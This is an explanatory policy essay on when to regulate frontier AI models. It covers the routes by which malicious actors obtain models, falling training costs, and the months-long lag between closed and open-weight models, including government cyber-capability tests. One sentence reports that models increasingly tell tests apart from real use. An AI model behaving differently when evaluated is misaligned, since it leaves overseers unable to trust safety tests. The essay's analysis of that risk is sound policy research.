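# When to Start Regulating Advanced AI, Given Who Can Misuse It

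## The timing question and the terms it uses

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build them, and customers use them to write software, work through scientific problems and carry out long tasks on a computer. Some of these abilities are also useful to a malicious actor, meaning a state, criminal group, terrorist group or individual who wants to use AI to cause serious harm. Governments can respond by placing legal duties on the developers of frontier models. People who agree about the danger often disagree about when those duties should begin, which is a separate question from what they should contain.

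Suppose a legislature is considering a bill that would require developers of the largest models to test them for dangerous abilities and publish plans for handling what they find. Experts testify that no model on the market can yet help anyone cause a catastrophe. A model released next year, or in three years, might. If the legislature passes the bill now, companies bear the cost immediately, and they may end up testing for the wrong abilities. If it waits for proof of danger, that proof may be an attack, or a dangerous model that thousands of people have already downloaded. It could also pass light requirements now and tie heavier ones to a trigger, a measurable condition that brings a rule into effect.

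When to start regulating advanced AI depends largely on factual questions: which malicious actors can get a capable model, how soon after its developer they get it, how much it helps them, and how long a government needs to write and enforce a rule.

"Frontier" is a relative word. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research institute RAND, applies it to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones at the time of their development. A model that led the field in 2023 has therefore left the frontier, although it can still do everything it could then. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues also tied the term to danger, defining frontier models as highly capable ones that could have abilities posing severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" because they wanted some duties to apply before anyone knows whether a particular model is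 dangerous.

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, used to train a model. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that 10^26 FLOP would probably exceed the training compute of any model that existed in 2023. They acknowledged that compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's ability, because better data or algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with less compute.

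Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. Most open-weight models are not fully open source, since their developers withhold the training data and code.

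Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than with other available tools. A model that only repeats information found in any library gives no uplift, even if its answers look alarming. One model can give a lot of uplift to a novice and none to an expert.

### Five routes to a capable model

An actor with enough money can train its own model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The price of any given level of performance falls quickly, but almost no one can afford to develop a model at the newest level. Running a finished model is cheap. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that many more actors can therefore afford to misuse a frontier model than to create one. The other four routes all depend on that difference.

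The easiest way to use an advanced AI model is to open an account with its developer. According to Chan's Brookings Institution essay, *AI risks from non-state actors*, several hundred dollars buys the use of models that reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and outperform all but the best human programmers. But the customer gives up privacy, and the company can log requests, refuse them, close the account and call the police.

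People can run an open-weight model without going through the company that made it. The download is free, though the largest models need servers that the user has to rent or buy. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards more easily than a closed model's.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University collected sample answers from an OpenAI model and used them to train LLaMA, a model from Meta, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. They spent less than $600, not counting what Meta had already spent on LLaMA, and later research found that the copy, Alpaca, fell short of the original. Making a good copy also requires sending the original's developer a great many requests, which the developer may notice.

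Finally, an actor can steal the weights. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, says that a thief is then in the same position as someone who spent hundreds of millions of dollars training the model. RAND identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights and considered attackers from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states. The most capable operation on its scale can spend years and up to $1 billion on one target. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. But leaks can also give outsiders the weights. Meta released LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Know-how leaks too, sometimes in a brief conversation, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that such leaks can lower the barriers to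 dangerous capabilities.

| Route | Money | Skill | Exposure to detection | Actors with a realistic chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | Hundreds of millions of dollars | A large specialist team | High: computing on this scale is hard to hide | States |
| Use a company's service | Up to several hundred dollars | Little | High: the company can log requests | All four |
| Download open weights | Nothing for the weights; hardware or rental to run them | Moderate | Low: no developer sees the use | All four |
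| Distil another model | Hundreds of dollars for a weak copy, far more for a good one | Machine-learning experience | Moderate: bulk requests attract notice | States and organised criminals; terrorist groups and individuals for weak copies |
| Steal the weights | Varies with the target's security, up to $1 billion | Expert intrusion or a willing insider | High during the theft, low afterwards | States; organised criminals where security is poor |

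States appear in every row, and a law on domestic developers affects them least, because a foreign government can train its own model regardless of the law in California or Brussels. The other three types of actor mostly depend on what developers sell, release or fail to guard. Organised criminals usually want money, and an atrocity would hurt their business. A terrorist group or a lone attacker may want mass harm but lack the specialists to cause it, and uplift matters most in that case. Replying to Chan, Qi Haotian argued for judging uplift against an actor's baseline skills, and added that weak oversight of laboratories or materials can turn a modest gain in ability into a serious danger.

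The deadline for a rule also depends on the route. If the danger comes through a company's service, a late rule can still help, because the company can change the service overnight. Nobody can recall open weights, so a rule about releasing them has to be in force before the release. Thieves can take a model as soon as it exists, perhaps months before any customer sees it, so a duty to protect weights has to take effect even earlier.

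### From modest rules to strict ones

Legislatures can choose among several degrees of regulation. The range Anderljung and colleagues describe begins with self-regulation, in which companies agree on standards and certify that they follow them. Next is disclosure, in which a government can require developers to report on their models and can protect employees who reveal safety problems. US securities law has long required similar disclosure, through quarterly and annual financial reports. A stronger approach gives a supervisory authority the power to investigate, demand audits and impose fines.

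All of these let a company act first and answer for it afterwards, whereas licensing requires the company to get approval first. Under a licence to deploy, a developer must show that a model meets safety standards before releasing it widely, much as a drug company has to test a medicine before selling it. A licence to develop applies earlier. It has fewer precedents, but experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before they fly, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government and submit to inspection. *Certified Safe* calls for approval before training, which is at the strict end of the range, partly because of the risk of theft.

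Modest regulation means legal duties such as publishing safety plans, testing models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. A rule can still be modest if it imposes fines for neglecting these duties, but not if it requires developers to get a licence before they train or release a model.

The distinction matters for timing because introducing a rule too early does more harm with some rules than with others. A reporting duty imposed two years early produces some needless paperwork, while a licensing system imposed that early can delay harmless models and favour the large companies that can afford to comply. Anderljung and colleagues took licensing seriously but still thought that imposing it on the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. A legislature can reasonably conclude that it is time to require reporting but not licensing.

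### Collingridge's dilemma

The general problem is much older than frontier models. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and must be able to change the technology. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow."

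Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the car's design and use, but could not have foreseen smog or leaded petrol. Later generations could see the damage, but by then too much depended on the car for it to be changed easily. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Companies, workers and customers also develop an interest in keeping things as they are.

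Many writers cite the dilemma without discussing Collingridge's advice for handling it, an omission that Genus and Stirling set out to correct in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Collingridge thought that society could control technology. Since he considered early prediction hopeless, he recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, that it does little damage in the meantime, and that they can undo it at little expense. He also advised keeping several technical options open and avoiding reliance on a few very large installations. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) offers policymakers two ways out of the dilemma, flexible rules and early forecasting, but Collingridge trusted only flexibility.

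Croy found a problem with this advice. Flexibility costs money, and deciding how much to spend on it requires some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, which is the kind of prediction Collingridge had ruled out. Croy answered that ignorance comes in degrees. The electric car of 1990 was new too, but people could foresee its effects far better than anyone in 1908 could foresee those of the petrol car. Frontier models seem closer to the electric car, at least with regard to misuse. Fraud, computer intrusion and biological weapons all existed before these models, but it remains uncertain how much a given model adds to those threats and when.

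Experience since 1980 is also evidence against the most pessimistic reading. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of it and finds that industrial democracies have often managed new risks well. Regulators let millions of polluting cars onto the road and cleaned them up afterwards. The article counts such late action as a success only where the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. Nuclear power and civil aviation were managed well, even though experts could not calculate the risks reliably, because competent organisations ran a limited number of facilities or standardised systems and hardly anyone opposed strict control. The article places artificial intelligence in a harder class of loosely defined technologies, whose dangers depend on how people use them and whose makers can evade a badly drafted rule.

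Frontier models fit both descriptions at different times. While a few companies are training them, they resemble reactors, with few sites to watch and competent operators. That advantage disappears once the weights are public. Acting late is then worse than in the dilemma Collingridge described, because the copies can't be recalled at any price.

Regulating early is no easier to get right. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models AI companies racing one another under regulation. It finds that a regulator would need to know how likely a disaster becomes when a company neglects safety, and how much faster the company moves by neglecting it. Where the risk is low and the gain in speed is large, regulation mostly slows down work that would have done no harm. Both quantities are highly uncertain early on, when a decision would be easiest to carry out.

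### How the question entered AI policy

*Frontier AI Regulation* brought the timing problem into the debate over frontier models in 2023. Its 24 authors included employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, which the proposed rules would bind. They wrote that the models then in use did not yet appear to have the severe dangerous capabilities they had in mind, but urged governments to prepare on the assumption that the next generation might. They did not settle how far governments should go. In a summary under the same title, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager favoured "preliminary measures now" and listed whether a licensing system was needed among their open questions. They also called it healthy to suspect a paper with industry authors of leaning towards industry's interests.

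In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic misuse that no model had yet made possible. The governor vetoed it. Around the same time, a number of researchers and investors called for "evidence-based" AI policy, some of them as an argument for delaying regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) replied that some rules produce evidence, so postponing transparency requirements until there is more evidence makes that evidence harder to collect.

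Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the current timing problem, in which regulating too early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. They also report that the facts have changed since 2023. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Testing before release has also become less reliable, since models now more often distinguish a test from real use. A legislature considering a bill to regulate advanced AI today may be unable to establish whether dangerous models already exist.

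## What it costs to train a capable model, and how fast the cost falls

A frontier training run in 2026 costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses data from the research group Epoch AI, shows that the record cost of a run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. These estimates include the cost of the chips only in proportion to how much of their working life the run uses. Jeetu Patel, the president of Cisco, gave a much higher figure of $3 billion to $5 billion per model in August 2026, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), but Cisco sells equipment to data centres and his figure may cover far more than one run.

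Most of the money goes on chips. According to Epoch AI, the largest training run of known size took about 5 × 10^26 operations (FLOP) and produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) calculates the cost of a run by dividing its FLOP by the number one chip performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rent. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 30 per cent of that. At $2 an hour, a run the size of Grok 4's would take some 470 million chip-hours and cost about $940 million. Finishing it in 100 days would take 195,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.7 million in total.

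Buying the machines takes far more capital than renting them. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, and Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 at almost $10 billion.

The developer also has to pay for the experiments that precede the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about 10 per cent of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The share was 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, two Chinese companies with research compute budgets of $216 million and $141 million over roughly a year. A company that follows the leaders already knows what worked, so it should be able to skip some experiments and spend a larger share on the final run. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds in general.

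Besides chips, a developer needs specialists. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars for models such as GPT-4. According to Epoch AI, hardware made up 47–67 per cent of the development cost of such models, research staff 29–49 per cent and energy 2–6 per cent. Data was less of an obstacle at the time, at least for general-purpose models, which learn largely from text that many developers can collect.

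Large technology companies and wealthy states can meet these requirements. A rich criminal organisation might find the money for a smaller run, but it would struggle to acquire 195,000 chips and recruit a research team without anyone noticing. Terrorist groups and individuals have no realistic chance of meeting the requirements. They could train a dangerous model themselves only if matching an older frontier model became cheap.

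### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) analyzes how the fall in that price affects different actors. In its model, an investment of i dollars buys a compute budget b = f_h(i), which depends on the hardware's price performance, or the number of operations per dollar. That budget yields an AI model with performance p = f_a(b), which depends on the efficiency of the algorithms. Compute efficiency combines the two steps, p = f_a(f_h(i)), so it rises when either chips or algorithms improve.

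The price performance of machine learning chips has doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Together, these rates imply that costs fall about 160-fold over four years. The observed fall was close to that. Training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Language models have become cheaper too. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

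Higher compute efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, which is as true for the richest developer as for anyone else.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the combination with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each spending a constant amount. At the start, none of them can train a model with some "Capability X". As compute efficiency rises, the large investor becomes able to do so first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor has moved on to models with abilities that neither of the others can reach.

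Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the largest investors to reach dangerous capabilities first. All three actors improve together, so whoever spends most will normally be the first to pass any capability threshold, harmless or dangerous. In reality the leaders' advantage is larger than in the example, because they keep increasing their spending. Investment in AI companies rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021. The leaders also keep more of their discoveries to themselves. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

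This sequence has exceptions. AlphaFold, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3. A specialised biological model could be dangerous without being expensive, and a rule aimed at the biggest spenders would not cover it. The first developer to build a dangerous ability may also fail to notice it until customers are using the model. The sequence also no longer holds if the leading developer releases its model's weights or someone steals them.

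For general-purpose models, though, the argument gives governments a reason to start by supervising a few large developers. Pilz and colleagues claim only that this addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time".

### From a rate to a date

How long that time lasts depends on how fast costs fall. Suppose that training a model with a dangerous ability costs C today, that an actor can spend B, and that the cost falls g-fold each year. After t years the cost is C / g^t. The actor can afford the model when this equals B, which gives

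t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a model that costs $100 million today and an actor with $1 million, C/B is 100. The wait is about 4.2 years if the cost falls threefold a year, 2.6 years if it falls sixfold, and 1.1 years if it falls sixtyfold. The table gives the wait for other budgets as well, and adds a rate of 16.

| Budget for a model that costs $100 million today | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
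|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| $1 million | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| $10,000 | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 3.3 years | 2.2 years |

If the cost of training a given model falls sixfold each year, an actor with a tenth of the money waits only 1.3 years longer to train it. The length of the wait depends heavily on g, the factor by which the cost falls each year, and researchers' estimates of g measure different things.

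The compute needed to train a language model to predict text equally well falls by a factor of about 3 each year, according to research on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses an estimate of 2.8 from this work. These figures leave out gains from later stages of training and from distillation, so they are probably too low for an actor who only wants to match an existing model.

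The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which measures what models can do by combining scores from about 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, for around 200 models. A single benchmark cannot track progress for long, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100 per cent. The researchers therefore gave each model one number for its capability and each benchmark one for its difficulty, and fitted S-shaped curves that link the two. They then compared the capability of frontier models with the compute used to train them, to separate the effect of better software from that of more compute. They concluded that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. One number per model is a simplification, and some developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks without improving them at anything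 else.

The estimate near 60 comes from an informal analysis of models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the author tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach that score, and measured how fast this record fell. The weighted average was a 57-fold fall a year, but the median was 16-fold, and individual rates ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold. Leaving out two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute lowered the average to 44-fold. The author's best guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure was between 2 and 200.

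This last method measures catching up, which is closer to what matters for misuse, because an attacker only needs to match a dangerous model. Followers have an easier task, since they can train on the leaders' outputs and already know that the goal is achievable. But the method is biased towards finding fast falls in cost. Newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the tests, and many of them reason at length before answering, which moves part of the cost from training to use. The median, 16, seems a safer guide than the average, 57, and it implies a wait of 1.7 years in the $1 million example.

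All of these estimates count operations, not dollars. If chips double in price performance every two years, operations also get about 1.4 times cheaper each year, which shortens the three waits in the example to roughly 3.2, 2.2 and 1.0 years. Other omissions make the waits too short. The formula covers only the cost of the final run, not the experiments or the staff, and expert companies built the models that set the records. The formula therefore estimates when a competent developer could afford the run, which may be years before a terrorist group could carry it out.

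### What it costs to run a finished model

Anyone who rents access to a model or downloads its weights pays only to run it, and that cost falls at a different rate from the cost of training. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of running models using price lists from April 2024 to October 2025. They multiplied each model's price per token, the fragment of text by which companies charge, by the number of tokens it used to complete a benchmark. The number of tokens matters because a model that reasons at length can be cheap per token but expensive per answer.

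Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of achieving a given score on science and mathematics tests fell five- to tenfold a year. For programming, the data were too sparse to establish that the cost fell. On the science test, prices fell 31-fold a year at the highest level of performance but only 1.7-fold at the lowest. To estimate how much of the fall came from better algorithms, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which sell close to cost because many companies can compete to host them. After they removed the effect of cheaper chips, the remaining fall was about threefold a year.

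In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, and found a faster fall in price of about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Electricity, batteries and DNA sequencing never became cheaper so quickly.

These rates help show when someone who already has access to a model can afford to use it for a demanding task, so they do not belong in a calculation of training costs. If a long computer intrusion costs $10,000 to run today, a 13-fold annual fall brings that to $100 in about 1.8 years. Total spending may not fall, however. In *The Price of Progress*, the cost of completing a whole benchmark stayed flat or rose over time because people kept switching to larger models that reason for longer. An attacker will likewise keep paying a high price if they always want the best model, but will soon pay very little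 if their plan works with last year's.

### Whether small developers catch up

Pilz and colleagues expect the leaders to stay ahead unless performance hits a ceiling, but *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* argues that small developers will catch up. It compares a leader, whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 on each training run. For both, chips improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold. The meek developer's effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year and the leader's about 14-fold.

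The leader pulls away in compute at an enormous rate, but compute has diminishing returns. Prediction error follows a curve of the form L = A × C^(−α) + L₀, where C is effective compute, α is about 0.155 and L₀ is an error that no amount of compute removes. The gap between the two developers is

A(3.9^t C₀)^(−α) − A(14^t C₀)^(−α)

where C₀ is the compute they both start with. Each term shrinks towards zero, the leader's sooner. The gap first widens, peaks after about 3.3 years, and then closes. If α is 0.057, as in an older study of the same relationship, the peak comes after about ten years.

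The evidence for this is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models that are cheap to run had quickly narrowed the gap with the best models on a test of general knowledge. When they compared models of a fixed size, as a rough stand-in for a fixed training budget, the gap stayed constant or grew, and they called the data inconclusive. Their argument also assumes that models learn from a fixed body of human text. Developers now train models on material that models generate and on tasks that they learn by trial and error, and it is uncertain whether returns diminish in the same way with these methods.

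A year later, three of the same researchers and two colleagues proved in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026) that whether small developers catch up with large ones depends on what one measures. If a score has an upper limit, small developers always catch up eventually, because the gap vanishes as both approach the limit. Without a limit, the gap closes only if the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and few useful quantities grow that slowly. Chess has both kinds of measure. The strongest engines may keep improving indefinitely, but any cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so the extra strength makes no difference against human opponents.

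How capable a model looks depends on the measure. Its success rate on one-hour programming tasks cannot exceed 100 per cent, so small developers will approach the leaders on that measure. The length of the longest task it can usually complete has no such limit, so the leaders can keep extending their advantage there.

Some dangerous abilities resemble the one-hour task. If a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, most of the harm is already possible, and a better model adds little. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that many small developers may eventually reach such thresholds. Other factors in misuse, including the number of targets an attacker can hit at once and the speed of an attack, have no obvious limit. An attacker facing an active defender has to outperform that defender, so a small lead can be decisive.

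This dispute matters less than it first appears for deciding when a rule should start. The access effect alone brings a fixed capability threshold within an actor's budget, however far ahead the leaders are by then. Their lead affects how well a society can defend itself with better models, and how long governments can deal with only a handful of companies, a period Gundlach and colleagues call a "governance window". Even where small developers will eventually catch up, the leaders may first pull further ahead for years, and they can lengthen the window by keeping their methods secret.

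### Whether better algorithms help small training runs

The calculations so far apply one rate of algorithmic progress to everyone. If the important advances help only in very large training runs, a small actor's costs fall more slowly than they would at the average rate.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divide algorithmic advances into two kinds. Compute-independent advances bring similar gains in small and large training runs. Compute-dependent advances bring large gains in large runs, but in small runs they help little or not at all, and can even hurt performance. The paper measures each advance by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given performance divided by the compute the new method needs.

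Sanderson and colleagues' main example of a compute-dependent advance is the transformer, the design behind modern language models. It processes all the words in a passage at once, which lets a developer spread the work over many chips, but its overhead outweighs the benefit in small models. They estimate its gain at 20- to 50-fold. To test the distinction, they trained small language models with and without various techniques. Three compute-independent techniques together gave a gain of up to 3.5-fold, while the compute-dependent ones made the smallest models worse. Josephson (2025), a member of the team, suggests in a summary, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 per cent of the total historical gain.

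*Meek Models* is more optimistic about small developers, but other research supports Sanderson's team. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it reconstructs, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to two changes. Developers moved from an older design to the transformer, and they found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more in larger training runs. The figure is extrapolated from experiments, but it implies that developers with a lot of compute have gained more from algorithmic progress than small ones.

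Tom Davidson, a researcher whom Josephson cites, objects that scientists can test an idea in small experiments and extrapolate, and that progress has not slowed even though few organisations carry out frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more than an independent researcher can get. Their disagreement is about who discovers new algorithms, but a malicious actor can use published ones, and then the relevant factor is the size of the actor's own run. Josephson's team tested only very small models and measured only how well they predicted text, so their results provide little evidence about distillation or later training, the methods a follower would most likely rely on.

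The final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took 2.8 million chip-hours, or less than $6 million at $2 an hour. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 31 million hours on better chips and performed no better. Josephson notes that the most valuable techniques DeepSeek used were compute-dependent, so a run costing a few million dollars is evidently large enough to get large gains from them, but one costing a few thousand may not be. The time given in the bottom row of the table above, for an actor with $10,000, is therefore more likely to be too short than the time given for $10 million.

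*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) agrees that progress has so far favoured large training runs, but suggests that a lasting shortage of compute might lead researchers to develop algorithms that make ever better use of small ones. University laboratories already do this to some extent. Chip restrictions might then slow the leading developers while speeding up work on methods that people with little money can use.

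## How a capability spreads from the leading laboratories

An actor with $1 million who wants to train a model that costs $100 million today has to wait one to four years for the price to fall far enough. A company usually publishes the weights of a comparable model in less than a year, and that company pays the full cost of training it. Most attackers can therefore download a model and never need to train one.

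Companies have ordinary reasons to publish a model's weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that customers can run the model privately, adapt it to their own work and count on it not to change. Several of the leading open-weight models of 2026 come from Chinese companies, including Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Once weights can be downloaded, nobody can recall them or rely on their safeguards.

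The lag is the time between when a capability first appears in a closed frontier model and when it appears in a model anyone can download. During the lag, a few companies can decide who uses the capability.

### Measuring the lag

Researchers measure the lag by testing an open-weight model and finding the earliest date on which a closed model scored as well. Raschka (2026) does this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched one that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so by 3 December it had reached 93 days. At release, the other major models Raschka lists were between 71 days behind (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, in 2024) and 175 days behind (Amazon's Ergo, in December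 2026).

Because the lag rises and falls, an average over a long period is more informative than the figure for one release. Epoch AI published such an average in October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each score that both closed and open-weight models had reached, it measured how much later the open-weight models got there. The average lag since January 2023 was 3.5 months, which Epoch AI rounded to three, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Individual cases varied much more. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Llama 3.1 405B briefly eliminated the lag in the summer of 2024 by matching the best closed model on the index.

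In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated the gap again, using a different method. For each day since 1 January, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the closed frontier had not been significantly better. The average gap was four months. Because the method changed, the rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap had widened. Both methods count a statistical tie as catching up. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the 2026 figure becomes six months.

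An informal analysis from 2026 compared nine public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, with eight private ones. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured how long after the first closed model crossed a threshold an open-weight model did too. The lag was 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. On both kinds, it was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since.

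Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on 16 June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Commerce Department, ran the downloaded weights on its own servers. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, in December 2025.

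### The lag in cyber capabilities

General indexes average dangerous capabilities with harmless ones, so they may be a poor guide to misuse. Among dangerous capabilities, researchers have measured the lag most often for cyber capabilities.

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, ranging from novice problems to ones that require ten years' experience, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro about as well as one from five months earlier. AISI also used simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack without help. One of these, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag behind closed models at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight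 models released between January and September 2025.

CAISI also placed GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities about four months behind. A month later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better. In joint tests reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the simulated attack "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulation has no active defenders and contains a deliberate path to the goal, so success shows that a model can attack a small, poorly defended network, but not that it can attack a well-defended one such as a bank's.

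Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that the model led all open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities and matched the level the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

Anthropic's researchers described a shorter lag for one particularly dangerous ability. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had strong capabilities of the same kind. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but test scores support the comparison. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into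 a working attack, CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57 per cent. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports 54 per cent for its model. Z.ai's test conditions may be slightly more generous, since it scored the earlier GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent and CAISI scored it at 21.

| Measurement | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, average since 2023 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average for 2026 | 4 months; 6 if ties do not count |
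| Informal analysis, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Informal analysis, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4–5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | About 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6–7 months |
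| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, best open-weight model | 3 months |

### Why the figures differ

Some of the disagreement comes from developers who tune their models to public tests. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 fell between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI compared the models on PortBench, its own unpublished test, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which is older than both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. It scored 42 per cent, against 61 for Opus 4.8 and 80 for Mythos Preview.

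Easy tests also hide the gap. On one high-school mathematics competition, GLM-5.2 scored 98 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 95 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

Private tests also have faults, some of which exaggerate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty installation can lower a model's score. Some closed developers have also had access to parts of supposedly private tests. The true gap on unfamiliar problems may therefore be smaller than 8 to 10 months. However, the informal analysis suggests that the gap could be larger than that in real work, where closed developers have more customers to learn from.

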